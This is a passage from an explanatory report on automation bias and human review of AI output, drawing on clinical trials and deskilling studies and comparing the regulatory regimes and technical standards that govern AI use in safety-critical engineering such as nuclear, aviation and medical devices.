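Most of the controlled evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors cases with known answers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American clinicians short written cases with chest X-rays and asked why each patient could not breathe properly. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when they also saw an explanation based on the X-ray image. A model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations, though the difference between those two figures could easily be chance.

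On these numbers, AI advice without explanations does more harm than good if more than about one case in five gets the biased kind of advice:

2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 20%

Few companies would buy a tool that performed that badly on average, but an average can hide clusters of errors. For example, a tool might help engineers with most relief calculations but mislead them on nearly all those for vessels that contain liquefied gas.

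Explanations may work better when they make an answer quick to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews earlier research and does not test people itself, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For a relief valve, a note reading "latent heat from the supplier's table, at 1 bar" would expose the mistake in seconds. Three paragraphs on why a list of hazards is complete would be no easier to check than the list itself.

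Newer trials have used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes during the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For one group, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given the original recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points.

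The course did not fully protect the doctors from flawed AI advice. The trial can't show whether it helped, because every doctor had taken it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so the gap compares flawed advice with good advice rather than with no advice.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, with a numerical accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. A warning about a particular answer seems more useful than a general reminder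 to be careful. But the traffic light depends on other models detecting the error, and they may detect planted errors more easily than errors they would have made themselves.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms from 40 cases, 12 of which came with a wrong AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating only 19.8% of the time, down from 79.7%. The most experienced readers held up better, at 45.5%, down from 82.3%. The paper also describes a study in which people wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under either label. This suggests that a respected colleague's wrong answer can also mislead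 a reviewer, so part of the remedy is to have reviewers think about the problem before they see any answer.

Not every study finds strong automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and the three studies that found it under similar conditions found much weaker evidence. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, a computer classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had used an AI-prepared consultation from the notes of those who had not, so the doctors do not seem to have simply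 copied the AI's text. However, the trial did not give them wrong advice, so it provides little evidence about whether they would have caught it.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill to check

A reviewer who stops doing a task may become worse at judging it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. After the introduction, doctors worked with or without the AI depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

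The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall, but other factors might. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that statistical adjustment may not have fully removed, and that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

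Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after adjusting for other factors. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

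The two results may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the loss could persist at a site that keeps its assistant permanently. The evidence is good enough to justify measuring reviewers' unaided skill, but not to predict how much of it they will lose.

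### From hospital cases to engineering documents

Doctors in these trials had minutes for each case, while an engineer may have weeks. Nuclear reviews also pass through several people, who must write down their reasons, and an engineer can check a relief flow by recalculating it, which a radiologist can't do with a shadow on an X-ray. Stein accepts that all of this helps but argues that slow review has its own dangers: reviewers get used to a reliable tool over months or years, hand over the tedious reading of huge documents, lose skills they no longer practise, and each assume that somebody else has checked.

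According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and junior staff and non-specialists agree more often with its wrong answers. A 208-page licensing document is much harder to verify than a single diagnosis.

The trials also differ from engineering work in how often the advice is wrong. The doctors in Pakistan were given deliberate errors in half of their cases, so an alert doctor had some chance of becoming suspicious. An engineer might see a hundred correct calculations before the first wrong one. On the other hand, people may take less care over six invented patients in 75 minutes than they would over a real vessel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable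 people are.

A plant manager therefore cannot assume a 14-point drop. Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear review, because few reviewers have used AI on a large scale. But the direction of the effect carries over, as does the finding that experts are subject to it even when they know the tool can be wrong.

Stein's closest case of institutional failure is from 2003, when American crews operating Patriot missiles in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as threats. Three people were killed. A later analysis attributed the errors to unwarranted trust in those classifications, which it traced to training and organisational culture as well as to the crews. The crews had far less time to decide than an engineer has, but a plant can also train people to trust a tool without teaching them how to check it.

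### A review procedure for safety findings

Stein writes about AI that helps people review risk assessments, not AI that builds them. His recommendations also fit AI-drafted engineering work, since the reviewer faces much the same temptation. For example, the assistant might conclude that a relief valve rated at 9 kilograms a second is large enough because the fire would produce only 8.

A qualified reviewer who has not seen the assistant's conclusion uses the original data sheets to calculate a flow of 10 kilograms a second, and writes down that the valve is too small. The reviewer opens the assistant's answer only after recording this. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. The written record also makes it harder for reviewers to persuade themselves that they had agreed with the AI all along.

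Having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's output is not enough. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, their revised estimate crossed an important 25% threshold, which corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and replaced a right one 38 times. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The experts abandoned a right answer in about 7% of assessments, which is within the 6% to 11% range that Stein reports from older medical studies.

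The site therefore needs a rule for disagreements. It could let a reviewer change the first answer only after finding and recording the exact cause of the difference. Here the reviewer would trace the difference to the latent heat and keep the 10. Stein wants reviewers to document their doubts and any case where their judgement differed from the AI's, and warns that none of this will work if managers penalise people who raise objections.

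Links to sources speed up the comparison. Stein proposes that every AI finding link to the requirement, standard, document or fact it depends on. Like records of AI use, these links also help the site find every document that an error affects.

The assistant should also state its assumptions and how much they matter. Writing only "The valve is adequate" encourages the reviewer to sign off without checking. It would be more useful to write that the valve can pass 9 kilograms a second, and that the flow is 8 with a latent heat of 375 but would be 10 with a latent heat of 300. The reviewer can then see that the conclusion depends on the latent heat. A statement that the model is 95% confident would be less useful because the reviewer can't check it.

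One named person then approves the finding and should remain responsible for it, even if a team reviewed it, the procedure was followed and the tool has a good record. The cockpit experiments suggest that adding a name to a form will not be enough if the person doesn't feel responsible. Having the approver explain the calculation aloud to a colleague might help, because that is hard to do without understanding it.

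Reviewers also do some of their work without AI, on a fixed schedule, to keep the skills they need to judge its output, so the site has to keep the older calculation tools and data available. These exercises may not be enough on their own. The doctors in the Polish study were already working without AI on some days, and their detection rate still fell. A site should therefore score the exercises against known answers.

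### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The remaining control is to insert errors deliberately and count how many reviewers catch. Stein suggests tracking this count alongside how often reviewers accept or change the AI's recommendations. A rising acceptance rate could mean a better tool or less careful reviewers, and planted errors help tell the two apart.

Suppose a site plants 20 errors in AI-drafted calculations over a year, and reviewers catch 16. The estimated catch rate is 80%, but a team whose true rate is 60% would catch 16 or more by luck about one time in twenty. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Its lower end is the catch rate at which reviewers would have a 2.5% chance of catching 16 or more, and its upper end is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of catching 16 or fewer.

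| Planted errors | Caught | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 44% to 97% |
| 20 | 16 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 80% | 74% to 85% |

Ten planted errors are too few for the site to measure its reviewers' catch rate precisely. A team that catches all ten could still have a true catch rate as low as about 74%. To support the claim made for the weld reader, 90% detection at 95% confidence, the reviewers would have to catch 29 out of 29.

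This uncertainty affects the site's estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose the reviewers also find 8 real errors in the documents that contain the 16 planted ones. If they catch 80% of errors, there were about 10 real errors and about 2 remain. At a catch rate of 56%, about six would remain, and at 94%, fewer than one on average. These estimates don't account for the role of chance in how many real errors the reviewers found.

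A site that plants one error a month would need more than eight years to plant 100, by which time it would have replaced the tool and many of the staff. Several sites could pool their results if they used the same assistant and reviewed its work in the same way. A single site could also run more trials by using old calculations with known answers, but reviewers would know they were being tested and would probably read more carefully than usual.

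The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, because reviewers may catch every misplaced decimal point and still overlook a missing step in an isolation procedure. Errors found in earlier AI drafts are a good source, though they exclude kinds that nobody has noticed yet. The site should also plant omissions by deleting a correct warning from the tool's output.

An error planted to test reviewers could reach the plant. Someone outside the review team should keep a list of the planted errors, and the site should hold every affected document until that person has restored the original and checked it. If fitters will use a procedure the same afternoon, the risk is not worth taking, and it is better to plant the error in a copy of an old job.

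Planting errors in drafts may improve review as well as measure it. Stein notes that pilots learn more from training with deliberate automation failures than from warnings that failures are possible. Reviewers who know that some drafts contain a planted error have a reason to keep looking. The site's measured catch rate may therefore be higher than the rate before the programme began, and it could fall again if the programme stopped.

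### The price of blind review

Blind review, in which the reviewer does not see the AI's answer, loses much of the time that AI saves. Suppose an engineer needs eight hours to do a relief calculation and a colleague needs two to check it, for a total of ten. With an AI assistant, preparing the calculation takes one hour and checking it still takes two, for a total of three. If the review is blind, the reviewer spends eight hours on a separate calculation and one comparing the results, which brings the total back to ten.

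For 200 calculations a year, the site would spend 2,000 hours without AI and 600 with AI and ordinary checks. Reviewing every calculation blind would bring the total back to 2,000. Stein therefore limits blind review to safety-significant findings, where the consequences of an undetected error justify the extra hours. If 20 of the 200 calculations qualify, the total is 740 hours, and the site keeps 90% of the time saved by using AI.

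For cases in between, the reviewer could instead spend ten minutes on a rough estimate before opening the assistant's answer. For the relief valve, the estimate takes a single division, and the result of 10 is enough to cast doubt on an answer of 8. A rough estimate would not reveal a subtle error in a long document, but making one forces the reviewer to think about what the answer should be.

If the site selects safety-significant findings for blind review only from the problems the assistant raises, reviewers will never look at the ones it missed. "No differences found" has to count as a finding too. The site would do better to choose what to review by equipment before the assistant runs, for example by including every relief valve on a vessel of liquefied gas, so that the choice doesn't depend on the assistant's output.

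### When the reviewer makes the answer worse

All of this assumes that a person improves the result. Where AI is more accurate than its reviewers, they may spoil more right answers than they correct wrong ones. Suppose an AI gets 50 answers wrong out of 1,000. A reviewer corrects 20 of them but wrongly changes 30 of the 950 right answers, which leaves 60 errors. More generally, if the AI's error rate is e, the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share w of its right answers, review reduces the number of errors only when

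e × c > (1 − e) × w

If a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's errors (c = 40%) and the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the review does net harm when the reviewer changes more than about 2% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, that limit falls to 0.4%, so a reviewer can more easily do net harm as AI tools improve.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning on written cases, but that the model alone did better than doctors with or without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of such trials, gives the scores as 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it and 92% for the model alone. The doctors with GPT-4 therefore had access to better answers than the ones they gave. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the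 argument is probably stronger today for tasks of this kind. A 2026 paper in *Science* tested a later model, OpenAI's o1-preview, on cases that included the records of 76 emergency patients. M3 Global Research reports that the model named the right diagnosis or something very close about 80% of the time, more often than the clinicians in the study.

Less human reading can also accompany better results in practice. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists still read the images, so the trial supports reducing human review but not removing it. Sánchez also cites a trial in 900 people with diabetes of a system that screens for eye disease without a specialist checking its results.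 The system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

Most of these tasks have a defined question and an answer that researchers can establish afterwards. The evidence is thinner for open-ended work. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) reports that 21 language models were much better in a test at reaching a final diagnosis than at the early reasoning, when a doctor has a vague complaint and must decide what to consider and ask. Finding the hazards of a new plant is more like that early stage than like reading a mammogram. Nobody has a graded set of safety cases that could be used to show that an AI outperforms the engineers.

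Doctors sometimes benefit from good AI advice. Stein cites a trial on chest pain in which help from GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another.

The objection applies most clearly to components such as the weld reader, whose accuracy a site can measure. But an error count gives a false alarm the same weight as a missed defect. A site could let radiographers add flags to the AI's list but require a second inspection, such as ultrasound, before they remove one. Their mistakes would then mostly cost money. If no type of override is safe in this way, the site can test the AI alone, the reviewer alone and the two together on the same cases with known answers, much as Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians with and without AI. If the combination does worse than the AI alone, the site should move its reviewers to work where they know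 something the AI doesn't, such as whether a drawing omits a bypass pipe.

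## What laws, regulators and standards require today

Companies in high-hazard industries must assess risks, check designs and report accidents whether or not they use AI. Rules written for AI add fairly little to these duties so far, and many are still drafts or have not yet taken effect.

Five questions help in comparing the regimes. Must someone assess the risk before using AI? Do the rules deal with unauthorised use? Who has to check the AI's output, and how independent must they be? Must anyone report AI errors? Do the rules cover AI in engineering paperwork as well as in equipment? The last question matters because the petrol tank example involves both. An AI component in the equipment warns of a stuck gauge, and a language model gave an engineer the wrong figure for the empty space above the shut-off level.

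### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI safety components in systems that supply water, gas, heating and electricity. They also include AI safety components of products such as lifts and pressure equipment, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

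Companies originally had until August 2026 to comply with the EU AI Act's rules for infrastructure and until August 2027 to comply with its rules for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved these deadlines to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

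From then on, the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, will have to manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, test it, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation using the system will have to follow the instructions for use and assign competent people to oversee it. Providers will also have to enable those people to remain aware of automation bias, although the experiments with pilots and doctors suggest that awareness alone gives limited protection.

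The 2026 amendments changed the definition of a safety component. AI now counts as one if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety does not count. Software that a gas supplier buys to run its storage tanks more efficiently could still count if a malfunction could overfill a tank, even if the developer calls it performance optimisation. The definition leaves open whether the supplier may assume that a separate shut-off would work if the software malfunctioned. Allowing that assumption would exempt much of the AI in a well-protected plant from the high-risk rules, while disallowing it would extend them to a great deal of ordinary control software.

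This question might not arise for the petrol depot, because petrol supply is not on the list of infrastructure. The depot's warning about a stuck gauge would be high-risk only if it were a safety component of a regulated product, such as certified equipment for explosive atmospheres. The Act's coverage depends on categories of product and infrastructure, so plants with equally severe hazards can have different duties.

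Older systems are also exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to put off improvements. A provider that sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements.

A company that adapts a general-purpose chatbot for a purpose that makes it a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, which may be more responsibility than it expects. The original provider must then help, for example by disclosing known failure modes, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Chatbot suppliers will probably put this prohibition in their terms.

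The language model that gave the wrong figure for the tank is probably outside the high-risk rules, because it is not a component of the tank or of any other product. The engineer's employer does have a weaker duty, already in force for organisations that use AI, to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The amendments make clear that it need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

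Aircraft, trains, cars and, since the amendments, machinery come under sector-specific laws. The Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. For machinery, AI safety requirements must apply by August 2028.

### Draft aviation rules that reach engineering tools

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first formal proposal on AI, a set of detailed specifications, in November 2025. EASA intends the specifications to cover the areas of aviation that the AI Act identifies, and eventually others. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would build the general framework into the rules for each area. EASA (2026) still described the first set of specifications as a proposal in September 2026.

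The agency also says that an AI tool used in engineering work may not need its own approval if staff fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on unverified output in a safety-related activity, the tool should be "qualified", meaning shown to be dependable enough for the risk involved. Similarly, DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, already requires developers to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output.

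Under this approach, the language model would have needed qualification if the tank's engineer had copied its answer of 5 cubic metres into the design, but not if the engineer had recalculated the empty space from the valve's test record. A general chatbot would be very unlikely to qualify. The approach sensibly encourages companies to check outputs, which is usually easier than proving that a language model is reliable. But it depends on what counts as full verification, and a company could be tempted to accept a reviewer's signature as proof. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

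### American nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relies on its general rules and has been checking whether they are adequate for AI. A review published in October 2024 examined its regulations and more than 500 guides. The NRC describes the framework as "generally sufficient", with some areas that may need clarification. (Its website now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order of September 2026, as NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains.)

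The review nevertheless found potential gaps in 71 guides, up to about one in seven. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists eight categories of gap, including guidance that implies a person will perform an action, testing programmes that may leave AI out, and special computations. An NRC working group considered nine ways to respond. It preferred several forms of new guidance, and ranked new regulations, reliance on industry AI standards and no change among the least desirable options. It also observed that without guidance, applicants and evaluators find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete.

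Two general NRC requirements apply to engineering work whether a person or an AI model drafted it. Someone other than the original designer must check safety-related designs, though the checker may work for the same company. Applicants must also give the agency complete and accurate information. The NRC has been rewriting its regulations under a May 2025 executive order, so the details may change.

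### British nuclear and workplace regulation

Britain leaves AI mostly to existing regulators, which apply five government principles, such as safety and accountability, in their own fields. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) considers its approach already well aligned with these five. In its policy paper, ONR applies the same regulatory principles to AI as to any other technology. A nuclear licensee that wants to use the weld reader therefore has to justify it in a safety case and reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable.

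HSE takes a similar approach at chemical sites and other workplaces. The law requires employers to assess risks to health and safety, and HSE expects them to do so for any use of AI that affects safety. Both regulators can already object to a dangerous use of AI under existing law.

ONR's draft revised assessment principles would add a more specific request, that owners disclose any substantial influence of AI. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). The principles guide inspectors and are not law, but an inspector who expects disclosure can ask for it, and a licensee that has not provided it has to explain why.

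### American medical-device rules

Medical-device law gives the regulator a more direct role. Manufacturers of most AI devices need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them, and usually get it by showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts also advise manufacturers to consider how well people and AI perform together. This advice fits the evidence that reviewers can make an AI's answers worse.

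Hospitals can use some AI without this review. Software that advises doctors is not legally a medical device if, among other conditions, it does not analyse medical images and the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This rule is reasonable when a doctor can check the advice in seconds, but less reassuring when a busy doctor has a long and plausible answer to read.

The FDA's rules also apply to some of the manufacturer's own paperwork. Since February 2026, they have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires manufacturers to validate the software in their quality systems before first use. If staff used a language model to sort complaints about a faulty pump, for example, the manufacturer would have to show that the model was suitable for the task. If an employee used an untested chatbot instead, the company would probably be in breach, even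 though the rule was not written with chatbots in mind.

### The regimes side by side

In the table, "law" means a binding requirement, including one that has not yet taken effect. "General" means the rule applies whether or not AI is involved.

| Regime | Risk assessment before use | Unauthorised use | Check of outputs | Error reporting | Engineering paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law from 2027–28, high-risk AI only | Law from 2027–28: follow instructions for use | Law from 2027–28: competent human oversight | Law from 2027–28: serious incidents | Law now: AI literacy |
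| EASA | Draft: evidence in proportion to risk | No specific rule | Draft: verify outputs or qualify the tool | Law, general: safety occurrences | Draft: covers tools in safety-related work |
| NRC | Law, general: safety analysis | No specific rule | Law, general: checker other than the designer | Law, general: events and serious defects | Law, general: design checks, accurate submissions |
| ONR | Law, general: safety case, ALARP | Draft: disclose substantial AI influence | Guidance: independent review | Law, general: incidents on site | Draft: owner oversees AI material |
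| HSE | Law, general; guidance applies it to AI | No specific rule | No specific rule | Law, general: listed injuries and dangerous occurrences | Law, general: operator answers for its safety report |
| FDA | Law: review before sale of most AI devices | Law, general: validate quality-system software | Guidance: assess people and AI together | Law, general: serious harm and some malfunctions | Law, general: validate quality-system software |

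These regimes are weakest on unauthorised use of AI. None has a rule aimed at an engineer who asks a public chatbot for a latent heat and writes the answer into a relief calculation. A regulator could still act against the company for a poor calculation, but probably only after somebody noticed the problem.

The column on checking also makes the requirements look stronger than they are. Requirements for a separate checker or a human overseer cover who does the check, but barely address whether that person uses different data or a different method.

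### Reporting an error before it causes an accident

Most reporting duties apply after harm or a dangerous event. Once the EU's rules for high-risk AI apply, providers will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within 2 days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. British employers must report certain injuries and listed dangerous occurrences, and nuclear licensees must have arrangements for reporting incidents on their sites. EU aviation law requires people to report occurrences that may pose a significant risk to safety, normally within 72 hours.

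These rules would cover a tank overflow caused by an AI error, at least where the spill met the legal threshold. They would generally not cover an error that a reviewer found in a draft. Suppose 20 depots use the same isolation assistant, and it leaves the same bypass pipe out of all their procedures. If each depot has an 80% chance of catching the omission, 16 will catch it on average and 4 will miss it. The chance that all 20 catch it is about 1%. An early warning from any of the 16 could protect the other 4, but a duty to report accidents gives the 16 no reason to send one.

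Two American rules come closer to requiring such warnings. Medical device manufacturers must tell the FDA about a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt the first time. In the nuclear industry, companies must report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, and the rule covers safety-related design and analysis as well as hardware. A consultancy that delivered a faulty AI-assisted analysis might therefore have to report it, but an error it caught before delivery would normally stay private.

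Both rules are hard to apply to machine learning, because a wrong output is not always a malfunction. A detector sold as finding 90% of defects is within its specification when it misses one in ten. A single miss may therefore look unremarkable, but a cluster of misses in one type of weld would matter to every other user. Regulators could ask for reports of such patterns as well as of individual failures.

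The main objection to wider reporting is that there would be too many reports to read if every site reported trivial errors in AI drafts, such as a wrong page number. A workable threshold would be an error that could have disabled a safety function if nobody had caught it, such as the missing bypass.

### What the technical standards add

Standards can supply the detail that general laws leave out, but the main ones on AI in safety equipment are new or unfinished. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report published in January 2024, covers AI and functional safety, the field concerned with equipment such as automatic shut-offs. Because it is a technical report, it describes methods and problems but does not set requirements.

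The report sorts AI by its use and by how well engineers can assure it. At usage level A, AI is part of the safety system. Level B covers AI used to develop a safety system, so a language model that helped design the tank's shut-off would belong there. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that could still affect it indirectly. At level D, engineers have separated the AI so well that it cannot affect safety.

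The other scale has three classes. Engineers can assure Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. Nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods for Class III. A company can use the two scales together to spot problems early. If its AI is at level A and in Class III, the company should probably look for another design.

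ISO and IEC have been developing a three-part successor to TR 5469, TS 22440, which covers requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in 2025. A technical specification can contain requirements, so a dutyholder could write TS 22440 into a contract once it is final. That makes little sense with TR 5469, because a technical report contains no requirements.

The car industry is a little further ahead. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, from requirements and data through to monitoring on the road. It supplements two existing standards, one on faults in electronics and one on systems that work as designed but cope badly with some situations, such as low sun shining into a camera. It is no longer a draft, but it is a "publicly available specification", which ISO must later convert into a full standard or withdraw.

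SAE International and the European body EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, on how to develop AI-based products for aircraft and get them approved. It was still a draft in 2025, and the work has concentrated on models that finish learning before they enter service. The first edition will probably not be enough for companies that want to certify a continuously learning system or a language model that advises pilots.

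Industry bodies have produced guidance in the meantime. ONR lists a guide by the Institution of Engineering and Technology among the documents that participants in its 2026 trial found informative. The guide covers ten areas of risk and draws heavily on IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems.

None of these documents removes the limits of testing, and Dennis reports that existing AI standards do not readily address the gaps in the NRC's guides. The standards are mainly useful because they give companies and regulators a common list of what to examine.

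### Goal-setting rules without settled good practice

ONR concluded from its trial that Britain's goal-setting framework can accommodate AI better than rules-based regimes, whose legislation, standards and guidance often need time to mature. The EU's experience offers some support for this, since it wrote detailed duties before the standards were ready and then had to postpone those duties by 16 months for infrastructure and a year for products. Throughout that time, a British licensee could propose an AI weld reader and ONR could judge it on its merits.

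Goal-setting regulation relies on good practice to show what is sufficient, but in 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency found "limited established relevant good practice" to use as a benchmark for AI, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*. In 2026, ONR still described good practice as emerging and not yet validated by extensive use and regulatory scrutiny. It expects that each application will probably need its own framework of evidence for now.

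Without a shared standard of evidence, inspectors can treat similar proposals differently. One inspector might approve a weld reader after 29 successful detections, while an inspector at another site asks for 300. Both could defend their decisions. The first company would have little idea whether its evidence was strong, even though it was accepted, and the second would not know how to plan its next project.

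ONR can answer that the dutyholder must prove a system is safe enough, so if nobody knows how to do that, the dutyholder must use something else. This matters most for severe hazards. According to ONR's account of research it commissioned, researchers have not yet found suitable ways to assure safety where AI failure would have significant consequences, though ONR sees signs that careful system design may make this possible for some applications. ONR's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* also describes AI technologies as having a low level of maturity.

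That answer works only if the regulator is willing to refuse. ONR also has a duty to help the companies it regulates grow, and one of the trial's two aims was to speed up the use of AI. A regulator can pursue these goals honestly, but a vague standard of proof makes it easier for them to influence its decisions.

In the US, the NRC's rules are more prescriptive than ONR's, yet its staff also struggle to judge completeness without guidance. This suggests that the dispute over prescriptive and goal-setting rules is partly misplaced, because good practice for assuring AI is immature under both. Goal-setting rules let companies proceed while good practice develops, whereas prescriptive rules are more likely to make them wait or to fail to cover their AI.

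However, regulators can write some fixed rules without mature knowledge of AI. They could require companies to record the model version used in a safety calculation, or to recalculate the size of every relief valve on a hazardous vessel. Goal-setting seems better for judging whether a weld reader is good enough, while simple rules seem better for making companies show where they use AI and carry out a few essential checks.

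### Whether safety cases encourage one-sided argument

Goal-setting regimes usually rely on safety cases, but some safety engineers doubt that these are a good way to find danger. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret unclear evidence in its favour. She prefers to start from hazards and look for ways the system could be unsafe. She also complained that there was little evidence that safety cases work.

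In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed not long before the accident, had missed the key dangers. The people preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some thirty years.

Supporters of safety cases draw a different lesson from the same accident. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep them but make them shorter, concentrate them on the main risks and call them "risk cases". A written argument also makes specific claims that a reviewer can challenge, which a collection of test certificates does not. If the case for the tank states that two independent layers prevent overfilling, a reviewer can ask what would make both fail and discover that both rely on the same gauge.

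Safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have tried to build the criticism into the method. Their approach, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to look for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and then resolve each one or openly accept that it remains. For the weld reader, one defeater would be that the test films contained no completely sound welds. This helps, but the same bias can affect which defeaters the authors think of.

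Language models make Leveson's objection more pressing, because an engineer who asks a model to argue that a tank is safe will get a fluent argument even if the tank is unsafe. It would be safer to have the model look for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) in a safety case that people have written.

ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes a revision of the British nuclear regulator's guidance after a government review called for simpler safety cases. Shorter documents would fit Haddon-Cave's advice and give reviewers more time for each claim. But a second calculation by a different method could be mistaken for duplication and cut, and it may be the most valuable part of a safety case for AI-assisted work.

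Both sides of the debate over safety cases rely mostly on individual accidents and experience. Nobody has run a controlled comparison of plants with and without safety cases, and it would be hard to do. The examples suggest that a safety case exposes weak evidence when a capable person has the time and authority to try to refute the case, but can otherwise make a weak system look sound.

### Who is independent enough to judge

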